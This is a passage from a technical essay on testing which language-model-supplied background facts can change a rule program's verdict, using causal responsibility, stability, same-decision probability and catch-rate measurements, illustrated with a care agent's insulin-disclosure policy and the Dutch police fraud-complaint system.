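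One of their examples is a search for the genres of all films by directors called Burton. The user expects Tim Burton's fantasy and horror films, but the results also include musicals. Ten facts contribute to musicals appearing in the results. Tim Burton's film *Sweeney Todd* has responsibility 1/3, because it becomes decisive once two other directors, David and Humphrey Burton, are removed from the database. Humphrey Burton's *Manon Lescaut* has responsibility 1/5. The three directors each have 1/3, which helps the user see that the real problem is that the search did not specify which Burton.

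The queries that Meliou and colleagues studied have no exceptions, so adding a fact can never remove an answer. Explaining an answer therefore requires only deletions, and explaining a missing one requires only additions. A rule program with exceptions can require both at once. For example, if the model wrongly states that the resident is asleep, it has omitted a true fact and asserted a false one, so the correction must add one fact and delete another.

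Thapa and Staab allow both kinds of change in a contingency set. Let F be the background facts as the model left them. A fact t is an actual cause of the verdict if there is a set G of other facts such that:

```
verdict(F with G changed)         = original verdict
verdict(F with G and t changed)   = opposite verdict

responsibility(t) = 1 / (1 + k)
```

Here k is the size of the smallest such G. If no such G exists, the responsibility is 0. "Changed" means deleted if present and added if absent.

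In the asleep case, `health_info(insulin_use)` has an empty contingency set and responsibility 1. Deleting `safer_option(tell)` leaves the verdict at "forbidden", and adding `emergency(tell)` then changes it to "permitted". So `emergency(tell)` has a contingency set of size 1 and responsibility 1/2. The same holds for `safer_option(tell)`, with the roles reversed.

The first condition in the definition matters because some changes flip the verdict on their own. Deleting `health_info(insulin_use)` and adding `emergency(tell)` also gives "permitted", but the deletion alone does that, so this pair is no evidence that the emergency matters.

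In the original case, where the verdict was "permitted", `emergency(tell)` and `safer_option(tell)` have responsibility 1 and `health_info(insulin_use)` has 0. If insulin use is not health information, the program permits the disclosure regardless of the other facts, so a false `health_info(insulin_use)` cannot make this verdict wrong, even in combination with other errors.

Thapa and Staab show that looking only for the smallest sets of changes that flip the verdict can miss causes. One of their programs reaches its goal if a gate is open and either none or all of n items are selected. At the start, the gate is closed and nothing is selected. Opening the gate flips the result, and any other set of changes that flips it also includes opening the gate. But each item is also a cause, with responsibility 1/(n+1), because it becomes decisive once the gate is open and all the other items are selected.

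Correcting such a program one fact at a time could mislead a reviewer. Suppose the gate should be open and every item selected, but the program starts with the gate closed and no items selected. Opening the gate gives the right result by luck. Selecting the first item makes the result wrong again, and it stays wrong until the reviewer has selected them all.

### Computing causes with a solver

Answer set programming can also be used to search for causes. *Specifying and Computing Causes for Query Answers in Databases via Database Repairs* (Bertossi, 2021) starts from a constraint that the query answer must not hold, which the database violates. A repair deletes a minimal set of facts so that the answer no longer holds. Every deleted fact is a cause, and the other facts deleted in the same repair form a contingency set for it.

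One rule in the program lets the solver choose which facts to delete wherever a combination of facts produces the answer. Other rules mark each fact as deleted or kept, list the deleted facts as causes, and pair each cause with the other deletions. The number of pairs is k for that repair, and the smallest count across all repairs gives the responsibility.

In one example with six facts, the solver returns three answer sets, one for each repair. The first repair deletes a single fact, which has responsibility 1. The other two each delete two facts, with one in common, so three more facts have responsibility 1/2. Bertossi can also add *weak constraints*, which the solver breaks as rarely as possible, to find only the repairs with the fewest deletions. In the example, this keeps only the first repair and so misses the three causes with responsibility 1/2.

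Bertossi's program handles deletions and queries without exceptions, and only sketches how to extend the method to negation. For the insulin example, a few lines of clingo can search through additions and deletions together. In the asleep case, these lines replace the model's background facts:

```
{ change(health); change(emergency); change(safer) }.
health_info(insulin_use) :- not change(health).
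emergency(tell)          :- change(emergency).
safer_option(tell)       :- not change(safer).
:- not permitted(tell).
```

The first line lets clingo change any of the three facts, and the next three work out which facts hold after the changes. The last line rejects any answer set in which the verdict is not "permitted". Clingo finds five sets of changes. Four delete `health_info(insulin_use)`, after which the other two facts can take any value. The fifth adds the emergency and deletes the safer option. The only two minimal sets are deleting the health fact alone and changing the other two facts together.

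A programmer can compute exact responsibilities in a program with exceptions by including two copies of the policy's rules, one for the facts before t changes and one for the facts after. Constraints require the original verdict in the first copy and the opposite verdict in the second. Clingo then searches for the smallest set of other changes that satisfies both constraints.

The number of solver runs depends on how many facts the search can change at once. Testing n facts one at a time takes n + 1 runs, including the first. Testing every combination takes 2ⁿ runs, which is over a million for 20 facts. A better method could avoid some of this work, but probably not in every case. Thapa and Staab prove that deciding whether a fact is a cause at all can be NP-complete, even for a fixed, stratified program without recursion. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but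 nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.

Their proof encodes an NP-complete problem, deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause of a logical formula. Each combination of background facts represents one assignment. The program derives its goal if a fact called `Switch` is present and no clause fails. `Switch` is therefore a cause exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, so a fast test for causes would also solve the NP-complete problem quickly.

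Queries without exceptions are easier. Meliou and colleagues show that a database can find all the causes of an answer to a conjunctive query in polynomial time, although computing responsibility is still hard for some of these queries. Thapa notes that later researchers corrected Meliou and colleagues' line between the easy and hard queries. Bertossi (2023) states in *From Database Repairs to Causality in Databases and Beyond* that computing an exact responsibility takes polynomial time plus a logarithmic number of calls to a solver for NP problems. Finding k by repeatedly halving the range of possible values would take about the same.

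These worst-case results describe what happens as the number of facts grows, but most individual cases should be manageable. The insulin example needs at most eight runs. With 20 background facts, testing every set of up to three changes takes 1,351 runs, which is practical for a small policy. However, that search would miss a verdict that changes only when four facts are wrong together.

### Tracing back from the verdict

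In a large program, many background facts cannot affect a given verdict, and tracing dependencies helps to exclude them. The trace from `permitted(tell)` leads back to `forbidden(tell)`, then to `health_info(insulin_use)` and `excused(tell)`, and from there to `emergency(tell)` and `safer_option(tell)`. If the program also had rules about storing medicines, the trace would never reach them, and the test could skip the facts they use.

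Counting each "not" between the verdict and a fact narrows the search further. There is one between `permitted(tell)` and `health_info(insulin_use)`, two on the way to `emergency(tell)` and three on the way to `safer_option(tell)`. Adding a fact can only help to produce "permitted" if the count is even, and can only help to prevent it if the count is odd. To overturn "permitted", the test therefore only needs to delete facts with an even count and add facts with an odd count. It can skip `health_info(insulin_use)`, which has an odd count and is already present. This shortcut does not work if some routes to a fact have an even count and others an odd one, as with the items in the gate example.

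The trace should follow every rule that could lead to the verdict, including those that didn't contribute to the current result. Existing explanation tools often cover less. *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics* (2008) describes graphs showing how the rules make an atom true or false in a given answer set, and *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* (2018) surveys this and related methods. Such an explanation can be correct but omit a cause. In the asleep case, the lack of an emergency is enough to explain why the disclosure has no excuse, so the explanation need not mention the safer option.

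Thapa and Staab give a similar example with two routes through a network. Only one route is open, but a link on the other is still a cause of the connection, with responsibility 1/3. The link becomes decisive after two changes, one that closes the open route and one that completes the other.

Integrity constraints make tracing less reliable. *Dynamic Consistency Checking in Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2014) discusses relevance, the property that an atom's truth depends only on the rules that lead to it. ASP does not have this property in general. A constraint elsewhere in the program can eliminate an answer set, and so can a rule that depends on itself through an odd number of negations. *Optimization of Bound Disjunctive Queries with Constraints* illustrates the problem with a program that must colour a graph in two unconnected parts. A question about two nodes in the first part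 depends only on that part, unless the second part has no valid colouring, in which case the whole program has no answer set.

A safer trace also starts from every constraint and every such loop. The insulin program has neither, so tracing from the verdict is enough. Some solvers can make a similar reduction automatically with *magic sets*, a technique that rewrites a program so that the solver works mainly on the atoms relevant to a question. *Dynamic Magic Sets for Super-Consistent Answer Set Programs* (2010) reports exponential speed-ups in some experiments and proves the method correct for programs that have an answer set no matter which facts are added.

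Constraints also affect responsibility, because they rule out some contingency sets. In an example from Bertossi's paper on repairs, the database lists John as teaching two courses and as a member of the computing department's staff. Each course entry has responsibility 1/2 for the answer that John teaches. If a constraint requires everyone on a department's staff to teach a course, removing both course entries means removing John's department entry too, so the responsibility of each course entry falls to 1/3. This correction is useful for background facts because a combination of errors that could never occur should not make a fact seem important.

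### Sensitivity and the chance of error

All these methods show how much a fact matters, but not whether it is false. In the original insulin case, `emergency(tell)` and `safer_option(tell)` both have responsibility 1. Few people would dispute that an unconscious diabetic is an emergency, but the safer option depends on the phone, the ambulance and the neighbour. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that responsibility assumes all the relevant facts are known. For uncertain situations they define *blame* as the average responsibility across the situations a person considers possible, weighted by probability. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which, that one has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10.

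The objection is correct, so responsibility does not measure risk. If the model has a 1% chance of being wrong about the emergency and a 20% chance of being wrong about the safer option, the second fact is far more likely to cause a wrong verdict, even though both have the same responsibility. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) also warns that degrees of responsibility do not behave like probabilities. In the asleep case, they add up to 2.

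A responsibility of 1/2 doesn't mean that a fact is half as likely to cause trouble either. If the model had a 10% chance of getting each of two facts wrong, independently, it would get both wrong 1% of the time. But in the asleep case both errors came from the same misunderstanding, so the chance of getting both wrong could be close to 10%. Looking only for single errors is therefore riskier than it seems when one misunderstanding affects several facts.

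Responsibility can also be a poor guide to which facts matter most. In an example from Bertossi's 2023 survey, a network has three routes between two points, with one, two and three links. Every link has responsibility 1/3, even though the direct link alone can connect the points. An alternative score, the *causal effect*, treats each link as present with probability 1/2 and measures how much it raises the chance of a connection. The score is about 0.66 for the direct link, 0.22 for each link on the two-link route and 0.09 for each of the others. A designer could partly answer the objection by replacing the 1/2 with estimates of how likely each background fact is to be true. However, good estimates are hard to get, and the calculation would also have to allow for errors that tend to occur together.

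Even without estimates of how likely each fact is to be wrong, sensitivity testing can show that some facts don't need checking. When a fact has a responsibility of 0, nobody needs to know its error probability in order to trust the verdict. Choosing which of the other facts to check also requires a rough idea of how likely each one is to be wrong.

### Gaps in the rules

Another objection is that the test relies on the same rules as the verdict. If the programmer had forgotten the condition `not safer_option(A)`, the trace would never reach the safer option, and the test would report the emergency as the only pivotal fact. The results would not show that the policy was missing an exception.

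Comparing test results with those from a correct set of rules might not reveal the gap. Thapa and Staab describe one program that reaches its goal if p is true, and another that also reaches it if q and r are both true. When only p is true, the goal has the same single cause in both programs, with the same responsibility. The programs disagree when p is false and q and r are true. Checking that two programs agree on every combination of facts is coNP-complete, so it can take as long in the worst case as the search for causes.

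This limitation matters less here because we have assumed that the rules are correct, but a person who knows the policy can still use the test to find mistakes in the program. If a care worker expects a safer option to matter but does not see it on the list of facts to test, they have good reason to ask for the rules to be reviewed.

The test can also expose facts that the model put under the wrong predicate, such as `medical_info(insulin_use)` in place of `health_info(insulin_use)`. In a case with no emergency, deleting the model's fact has no effect, but adding `health_info(insulin_use)` changes the verdict from "permitted" to "forbidden". A reviewer who sees both results can tell that the model generated the right fact but put it under a predicate that the policy does not use.

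## When no doubtful fact can change the verdict

An operator can look for errors that would change the verdict by testing changes to the model's facts. The operator can also stop relying on the model for any fact that someone has reason to doubt. To do this, the operator lists the doubtful facts, leaves them all open and works out which verdicts remain possible. A verdict is *stable* if every way of settling the doubtful facts leads to it.

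If the verdict is stable, nobody needs to check the listed facts, even if the model got several of them wrong. This is especially useful for contested facts, which may have no correct value. Two doctors who disagree about `safer_option(tell)` can both accept a verdict that holds on either view. Unlike with PACS, nobody has to estimate how many people share each view.

### Eight ways to settle the insulin facts

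Suppose that all three background facts in the original insulin case are in doubt. Each can be true or false, which gives eight assignments:

| `health_info` | `emergency` | `safer_option` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | forbidden |
| true | true | false | permitted |
| true | false | true | forbidden |
| true | false | false | forbidden |
| false | true | true | permitted |
| false | true | false | permitted |
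| false | false | true | permitted |
| false | false | false | permitted |

The model's answer corresponds to the second row. "Forbidden" holds in three rows, so "permitted" is not stable.

Settling a single fact can make the verdict stable. If the policy's definition of health information excludes insulin use, only the last four rows remain, and all of them give "permitted", so nobody needs to find out about the ambulance. Both verdicts are still possible if the definition includes insulin use. "Permitted" also becomes stable if someone confirms the emergency and rules out a safer option, because `health_info` then makes no difference.

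Clingo can test stability without running the program once for each row. Two lines replace the model's background facts:

```
{ health_info(insulin_use); emergency(tell); safer_option(tell) }.
:- permitted(tell).
```

As in the search for causes, clingo can set each fact to true or false. The constraint rules out "permitted", so clingo searches for a counterexample and finds the three "forbidden" rows. If the operator makes `health_info(insulin_use)` false by deleting it from the first line, clingo finds no answer set, which proves that "permitted" is now stable.

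A doubtful fact is *relevant* if settling it could help reach a stable verdict. All three facts are relevant here. Even `health_info(insulin_use)`, whose responsibility for the model's verdict was 0, is relevant because if it turned out to be false, errors in the other two facts could not make "permitted" wrong.

### Incomplete argumentation frameworks

Most of the formal work on stability comes from computational argumentation, which represents reasons for and against a conclusion as a graph whose nodes are arguments and whose arrows are attacks between them. Under a cautious method called grounded semantics, a solver accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects whatever those arguments attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers it has all rejected, and repeats the process until nothing changes. The remaining arguments stay undecided.

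An *incomplete argumentation framework* is a graph of arguments and attacks, some of them marked as uncertain. *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* (Odekerken, Borg and Bex, 2024) studies what a system can conclude from such a graph. A *completion* is the ordinary graph that results from deciding whether each uncertain element is present or absent. An argument is stable if it has the same status in every completion.

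The insulin policy fits this form. The argument that the agent may tell the neighbour is certain. The argument that this discloses health information attacks it, the emergency argument attacks the health-information argument, and the safer-option argument attacks the emergency argument. These three attacking arguments are uncertain, so there are eight completions, one for each row of the table. Grounded semantics accepts the first argument in exactly the five completions where the rule program gives "permitted".

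Odekerken, Borg and Bex define relevance using *partial completions*, which settle some uncertain elements and leave the rest open. A partial completion is minimal if the argument is stable but would stop being stable if any settled element were reopened. Adding or removing an element is relevant if at least one minimal partial completion includes that step.

"Permitted" has two minimal partial completions. One removes the health-information argument, and the other adds the emergency and removes the safer option. "Forbidden" also has two, and both add the health-information argument. One of these also removes the emergency, and the other also adds the safer option.

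*Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (Xiong and Zhang, 2025) calls a step *strongly relevant* to a result if that result cannot become stable without it. In the insulin case, confirming that insulin use is health information is strongly relevant to "forbidden". No step is strongly relevant to "permitted", because its two minimal partial completions share no steps. Someone who wants to justify withholding the information therefore has to settle the health question, but there are two separate ways to justify sharing it.

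Xiong and Zhang study whether a set of arguments is an *extension*, meaning that the semantics accepts them together. They prove that the answer is stable exactly when no uncertain element is relevant. The same holds for a rule program with two possible verdicts. Suppose two assignments give different verdicts. If we change one into the other a fact at a time, the verdict must flip at some step, and the fact changed at that step is relevant. A system that asks only about relevant facts will therefore always have a question left to ask while the verdict is still open.

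Checking whether a verdict is stable can take a long time in the worst case. The table also includes results from *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information* (Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2025), which studies ASPIC+, a formalism that builds arguments from defeasible rules. All three rows use grounded semantics.

| What must stay the same | Stability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
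| Status of one argument | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| Whether a set is an extension | polynomial time | in NP, exact difficulty unknown |
| Status of a conclusion from defeasible rules | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

In the worst case, coNP-complete problems take about as long as NP-complete ones, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder. To show that a fact is relevant in ASPIC+, a solver must find a set of answers that includes it and confirm that no further answer could undo the conclusion.

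Questions about sets are easier because they specify every accepted argument in advance. This doesn't help much with rule programs. The corresponding question would be whether the whole answer set stays the same, and the answer set changes whenever a background fact does. The results for single arguments and conclusions are a better guide to how hard a verdict is to test.

### When the Dutch police stop asking questions

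The Dutch police have used stability since September 2019 in an online system for people who think they are victims of trade fraud, such as fake web shops. Odekerken (2024), in *Arguing with incomplete information*, describes how it works:

1. The citizen writes a description of what happened. The system extracts facts from the text, and the citizen corrects any mistakes.
2. The system tests whether any further answer could change its advice.
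3. If so, it works out which facts are still relevant and asks about the one with the highest priority.
4. Once the advice is stable, the system stops asking questions and explains its conclusion.

In one of Odekerken's invented complaints, a buyer ordered a PlayStation, waited two weeks and received nothing, but the complaint doesn't say whether the buyer paid. Under negation as failure, the claim that the buyer paid would count as false. The police system instead treats it as unknown and asks about it. This prevents an omission from deciding the outcome, as long as the fact is on the system's list of possible questions.

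That list has 15 facts, and the system has 43 rules. Each fact can be true, false or unknown, which gives about 5.4 million possible states after contradictory combinations are ruled out. The stability test took 1.7 milliseconds on average. It is approximate and sometimes fails to detect a stable conclusion, but it never classifies an unstable conclusion as stable. Its errors may therefore lead to unnecessary questions, but they do not make the system stop too early.

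Odekerken and colleagues later built an exact test using answer set programming and compared it with the older method on cases generated from the police rules. The older method mislabelled 69 of 1,689 conclusions. The exact test took about a tenth of a second per case. Deciding whether one fact was relevant took 0.2 seconds on average and 4.8 seconds at most. The worst-case results therefore do not make these computations impractical for a policy of this size.

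By the time of Odekerken's account, people had used the system over 300,000 times. Its advice agreed with the police analysts' decisions on about 85% of submitted complaints. Agreement also depends on the rules, the citizens' answers and the analysts' judgement, so this figure does not measure the stability test alone.

A care agent would find it harder to settle its doubtful facts. Citizens usually know whether they paid, and legal experts helped to write the police rules. But nobody at the door can simply report whether telling the neighbour is the safest way to help the resident, because that requires a judgement about the ambulance, the neighbour and the resident's privacy.

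### The chance that the verdict would stand

Stability gives an unlikely assignment the same weight as a likely one. Suppose there is a 98% chance that insulin use is health information, a 99.9% chance that there is an emergency and a 0.1% chance that there is a safer option. If the three facts are independent, "permitted" has a 99.8% chance of being right, but it is still not stable. An agent that waited for stability here would probably wait too long.

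The *same-decision probability* is the chance that a decision would stay the same if the decision-maker learned the facts that are still unknown. Darwiche and Choi introduced it in 2010, and Choi, Xue and Darwiche gave the formal definition in 2012. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, restate it as:

```
SDP = Σ_h [ Pr(d | e, h) ≥ T ] × Pr(h | e)
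```

Here d is the hypothesis behind the decision, e is the known evidence, and h is one way the unknown facts could turn out. The decision goes ahead if the probability of d is at least T. The square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside them holds and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore adds the probabilities of all outcomes in which the decision would be the same.

In a rule program, the verdict is certain once every doubtful fact is known. The same-decision probability is then just the total probability of the rows that give the current verdict. For illustration, suppose that the three insulin facts are independent and have these probabilities of being true:

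- `health_info(insulin_use)`: 0.98
- `emergency(tell)`: 0.9
- `safer_option(tell)`: 0.3

One row gives "permitted" with `health_info` true, and its probability is:

```
0.98 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.6174
```

The four rows with `health_info` false all give "permitted" and have a combined probability of 0.02. The same-decision probability is therefore 0.6174 + 0.02 ≈ 0.637. This means the verdict has about a 36% chance of being wrong, even though the model's answer on each fact has at least a 70% chance of being right.

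The same-decision probability can also cover only some of the unknown facts, which helps show whether a particular check is worth making. Suppose the agent tells the neighbour whenever "permitted" has a probability of at least 0.5, and it can check only `health_info`. The probability of "permitted" is 0.63 if the fact is true and 1 if it is false. Both values meet the threshold, so the same-decision probability for this check is 1 and the check is pointless on its own. For `safer_option` it is 0.7, because finding a safer option would reduce the probability of "permitted" to 0.02 and change the decision.

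These results depend on the threshold. If the agent required a probability of at least 0.635, "permitted" would just pass at 0.637. Confirming that insulin use is health information would then lower the probability to 0.63 and reverse the decision. The same-decision probability for that check would fall from 1 to 0.02. *Same-Decision Probability* (Renooij, 2018) studies this kind of sensitivity.

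Chen and colleagues show that the probability of a hypothesis can be a poor guide to whether more information would change the decision. In one pair of examples, two of four sensors have detected an intrusion, and the threshold for acting is 0.5. In the first, the probability of an intrusion is 0.775, but there is a 22% chance that readings from the other two sensors would reverse the decision. In the second, the probability is only 0.599, but no readings from the other two could reverse it.

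In general, computing the same-decision probability is even harder than the relevance problems in the table, though Chen and colleagues' exact algorithm handled some artificial networks with up to 100 variables. The calculation is simpler for a rule program if all the doubtful facts are included, because each row then has a definite verdict, but the number of rows doubles with every extra fact.

### Whether the probabilities are good enough

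The accuracy of the 0.637 figure depends on the three probabilities used to calculate it. These could come from the language model's confidence in each fact, but a confidence of 0.3 corresponds to a 30% chance only if the model is *calibrated*. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines calibration to mean that, among answers given with confidence c, a share c are correct. If a calibrated model assigns a confidence of 0.3 to many possible facts, about 30% of them should be true.

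Calibration on average may not be enough. A model's confidence could match its accuracy on everyday facts in general, but the model could still underestimate how often an ambulance provides a safer option. A model also gives no confidence for a fact it leaves out, so someone has to ask it about every fact on the list. If a fact is contested and no authority has settled the term, there is no correct answer to test the confidence against.

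An operator who doubts the estimates can try a range of values. With the other two probabilities unchanged, a 10% chance of a safer option gives "permitted" a probability of 0.81, while a 50% chance gives it 0.46. The two verdicts are equally likely when the chance of a safer option is about 46%. If the operator can't tell whether the true chance is above or below that, the calculation doesn't favour either verdict, and the estimate of that chance needs improving.

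Independence matters less in this example. If the three probabilities stay the same, the chance of "permitted" is between 0.60 and 0.72 however the facts depend on each other. If the resident might only be asleep, a safer option and the lack of an emergency would tend to occur together. If there were a safer option whenever there was no emergency, the chance of "permitted" would rise to 0.71.

Dependence between facts can matter much more when a verdict needs many of them. Suppose a verdict stands only if ten facts are all correct, and each has a 95% chance of being correct. If the facts are independent, the verdict has about a 60% chance of standing. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

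### Errors outside the list

Both measures depend on which facts the operator lists as doubtful. If the list includes only the two facts the model wrote, the program treats `safer_option(tell)` as false in every row, and the chance of "permitted" appears to be 0.902 instead of 0.637. If the operator also considers the emergency beyond doubt, only `health_info` remains, and "permitted" becomes stable, with a same-decision probability of 1. But that verdict is wrong if the agent could have called an ambulance and told only the dispatcher.

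Filling in the rules from the case facts, as in the test for pivotal facts, would put `safer_option(tell)` on the list. It would still miss anything the program never names, and any error in the case facts themselves, such as a record that belongs to another resident. Listing more facts reduces the risk of missing one but makes stable verdicts rarer. An operator who doubted every fact would hardly ever get a stable verdict and would have to settle many facts that the model had probably got right.

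Some of the police system's disagreements with analysts are errors of this kind. By the time an analyst reviews a complaint, the police may have investigated the web shop because of earlier complaints and classified it as fraudulent. The system's advice was stable with respect to the 15 facts it could ask the citizen about, but those facts did not include the police's finding about the shop.

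## How to tell whether a check catches the errors that matter

Tests for pivotal facts and stable verdicts identify the doubtful facts that could change an outcome, but they don't show whether those facts are wrong. A system can check those facts by looking for contradictions, comparing answers from several samples or models, consulting sources or asking a person. An operator choosing among these checks needs to know how many wrong verdicts each would stop, how many correct ones it would delay, and what it would cost.

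### Three measures

Two of the measures are proportions:

```
catch rate   = verdict-changing errors caught / all verdict-changing errors
hold-up rate = correct verdicts held up / all correct verdicts
```

The third is the cost per case, including model calls, searches and people's time.

A check catches an error if the system then corrects the verdict, or withholds it because of a fact that is part of the error. Flagging some other fact should not count. For example, if the model has left out the ambulance and the check flags `health_info(insulin_use)`, a reviewer may confirm that insulin use is health information and release the wrong verdict.

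Even a fairly good check can stop more correct verdicts than wrong ones, because most verdicts are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong. A check that stops 80% of the wrong verdicts and 10% of the correct ones would stop 40 wrong verdicts and 95 correct ones.

Scoring also has to include the cases where a system withholds its verdict. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks that test whether systems can apply written policies. The scoring program for one of them, ConditionalQA, skipped any question for which the system had no recorded answer. GPT6 Luna had no valid answer for 24 of 285 questions and scored 52.3%, but only 47.9% when the missing answers counted as zero. Those answers were missing because of formatting failures, but a system that withheld verdicts on its hardest cases could raise its score in the same way.

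### Why counting false facts misleads

Suppose a model writes 1,000 background facts. Fifty are false, and five of those change a verdict, each in a different case. The table compares two checks, assuming that the system corrects every false fact they catch.

| | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| False facts caught | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Verdict-changing errors caught | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Facts correct afterwards | 99.5% | 96% |
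| Wrong verdicts left | 4 | 1 |

Check A looks far better on facts but leaves four times as many wrong verdicts. This could happen if the check looked facts up in an encyclopaedia, which would catch wrong dates but not a false `safer_option(tell)`. Missing facts make the fact-level score even less useful, because the 1,000 facts don't include them.

*Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) gives a real example from content moderation. The policy on disruptive behaviour applies to a message that targets a group, refers to one of seven characteristics such as race or gender, and contains one of five kinds of hostility. The small model gpt-4.1-nano judged each condition separately, and on most messages it got at least one wrong every time. If a message attacks people for their race, wrongly finding that it also refers to gender doesn't change the verdict. The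 same mistake would change the verdict on a hostile message about a group of football fans that refers to none of the seven characteristics.

### Errors that cancel out

Counting only wrong verdicts can miss errors that cancel each other out. Xiao and Cai found a tax program that reached the right answer through two mistakes. Alice supports her father Bob, and the statute allows an exemption of $2,000 for each of them. The program counted Bob twice and left out Alice, so it still got the correct total of $4,000. Removing only the duplicate reduced the exemption to $2,000 and changed the tax.

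Errors in background facts can cancel each other out. Suppose all three insulin facts are true, so the correct verdict is "forbidden", but the model omits both the emergency and the safer option. The verdict is still "forbidden". If a check restores only the emergency, the verdict changes to "permitted", which is wrong. A test should therefore rerun the solver after each correction to see whether fixing one error has made the verdict wrong.

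### Inserting errors into known cases

To measure a check's catch rate, a tester has to know where the errors are. The simplest way is to put them there:

1. Choose cases for which people have confirmed a complete set of background facts, and run the solver to get the correct verdicts.
2. Make altered copies by adding, deleting or rewording facts. Keep unaltered copies as controls.
3. Run the solver on each copy and record whether the verdict changed.
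4. Run the check on every copy without revealing which facts changed, and record what it flags and what it costs.
5. Apply its corrections, run the solver again and calculate the three measures.

If all three insulin facts are true, the third step gives these results:

| Change to the correct facts | Verdict | Changed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | forbidden | no |
| Delete `health_info(insulin_use)` | permitted | yes |
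| Delete `emergency(tell)` | forbidden | no |
| Delete `safer_option(tell)` | permitted | yes |
| Replace `health_info` with `medical_info` | permitted | yes |
| Delete both `emergency(tell)` and `safer_option(tell)` | forbidden | no |

A check that flags the missing emergency in the third row is right about the fact, but if it delays the verdict for that reason, the delay counts against the check.

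*NormWorlds-CF* (Zhang, 2026) uses a solver to label changes in this way. Its dataset has 270 small, artificial sets of rules and facts, each with four edited versions. In one example, apprentices may not enter an archive, but a higher-ranked rule lets them in for an emergency rescue. Deleting the emergency changes "permitted" to "forbidden", deleting the ranking leaves the conflict unresolved, and adding an irrelevant fact changes nothing. Zhang used pairs of original and edited versions to train and test language models, not checks on facts. After training, versions of the small model Qwen3-4B got the change in the answer right for only 61% to 75% of 240 new pairs, which is a good reason to leave this labelling to the solver.

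*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use controls when testing software that grades the work of AI agents. The test used 637 pairs, each with a faulty record of an agent's work and a clean one from the same task. The 13 kinds of fault included false claims of success. The paper's grader, Sauron, detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean records. Its score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which gives both equal weight. If only one record in 100 were faulty, the same rates would produce about two false alarms for every fault caught.

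### Choosing realistic errors

Errors inserted to test a check should be plausible. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes altered records of decisions and four general checks on them. One record reported a dissenting vote as agreement. Another applied a rule to a change made before a study started, although the rule was for changes made after the study had begun enrolling people. Both records passed all four checks because their form was correct. A test that used only misspelt predicates or missing brackets would make such checks look much better than they are.

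*CECOR* (2026) creates false claims for training error-correction systems. It inserts one error at a time so that errors cannot interact in uncontrolled ways. Testing single errors is a sensible start, but it would miss cases like the one where the model mistakes an unconscious resident for a sleeping one and gets two facts wrong together. The solver can find the pairs of changes that matter, and the tester can add those in a second round.

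Testers also need to weight inserted errors by how often models make them. If half the inserted errors are omissions but most of the errors models make are wrong predicates, the overall catch rate will be misleading. Testers could report a separate catch rate for each kind of error, then average the rates, weighting each by how common that kind is among the errors in a sample of real model output.

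The reference answers may also be wrong. Xiao and Cai found that the program behind one set of tax problems skipped an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero. Fixing this changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. In another benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, 279 groups of identical inputs had conflicting labels. At least some of these may be contested cases. Testers should keep those separate from the rest, because neither label is a safe standard for judging a check.

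### Generating counterexamples

Writing test cases by hand is slow, and people tend to test the exceptions they have already thought of. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses a language model to look for cases that a policy program gets wrong. The program sends small models narrow questions about a case and combines their answers with Python code. One generator reads the whole program and looks for clauses or exceptions that the program misses. Another takes a single question and writes cases where the question's wording departs from the policy.

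The generator gives each case a label and a reason. A teacher model then labels the case from the full policy without seeing either, and the case enters the training pool only if the two labels match. With the weakest model answering the questions, adding these cases raised scores on three of four tasks:

| Task | Without generated cases | With generated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a critic of fitness messages | 78.3% | 83.9% |
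| Checking research plans | 81.3% | 86.5% |
| Finding the dashboard items a user means | 74.4% | 78.2% |
| Deciding when to escalate a complaint | 81.6% | 81.5% |

The generated cases expose faults in the program, but the method could be adapted to test background facts. One model would alter a fact, and another would judge blind whether the altered version is false. Both should differ from the model under test. Mazza and Levi used Claude Opus 4.8 as both generator and teacher, so a misreading of the policy shared by both could go unnoticed. Discarding cases on which the two disagree also removes many contested facts, which makes the test easier than real use.

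A check that relies on a language model may also need several runs. Over five runs of the dashboard task, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once on 37% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for two open-weight models running the compiled programs.

### What added commonsense did to ARGOS's answers

Cotnareanu and colleagues built ARGOS, a system that adds commonsense statements written by a model to a problem until either the solver or a vote among the model's answers settles it. They tested it on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships, against self-consistency, which uses the vote alone. With Llama 3 70B, ARGOS changed 112 answers from wrong to right and 35 from right to wrong.

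They also tested whether the added statements had corrupted the puzzles. CLUTRR comes with a complete set of kinship rules, so they restored those rules, added ARGOS's statements and found that no answers changed. The 35 new mistakes therefore probably came from the model's votes, not from the solver working with false statements.

This is encouraging, but the kinship rules in CLUTRR have no exceptions. The model can safely write that if Hannah is Sam's mother and Sam is Mary's sibling, Hannah is Mary's mother. In real families, Sam and Mary may be half-siblings, so a benefits program that used the same statement could name the wrong person as Mary's mother.

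ARGOS also shows that a check's accuracy on individual facts may not predict how much it improves final answers. A person reviewed 50 statements that Llama 3 8B had written for FOLIO, a set of more varied logic puzzles, and found that the commonsense filter had judged 76% of them correctly. Yet removing that filter reduced accuracy on the 108 puzzles only from 81% to 79%, a difference of about two puzzles.

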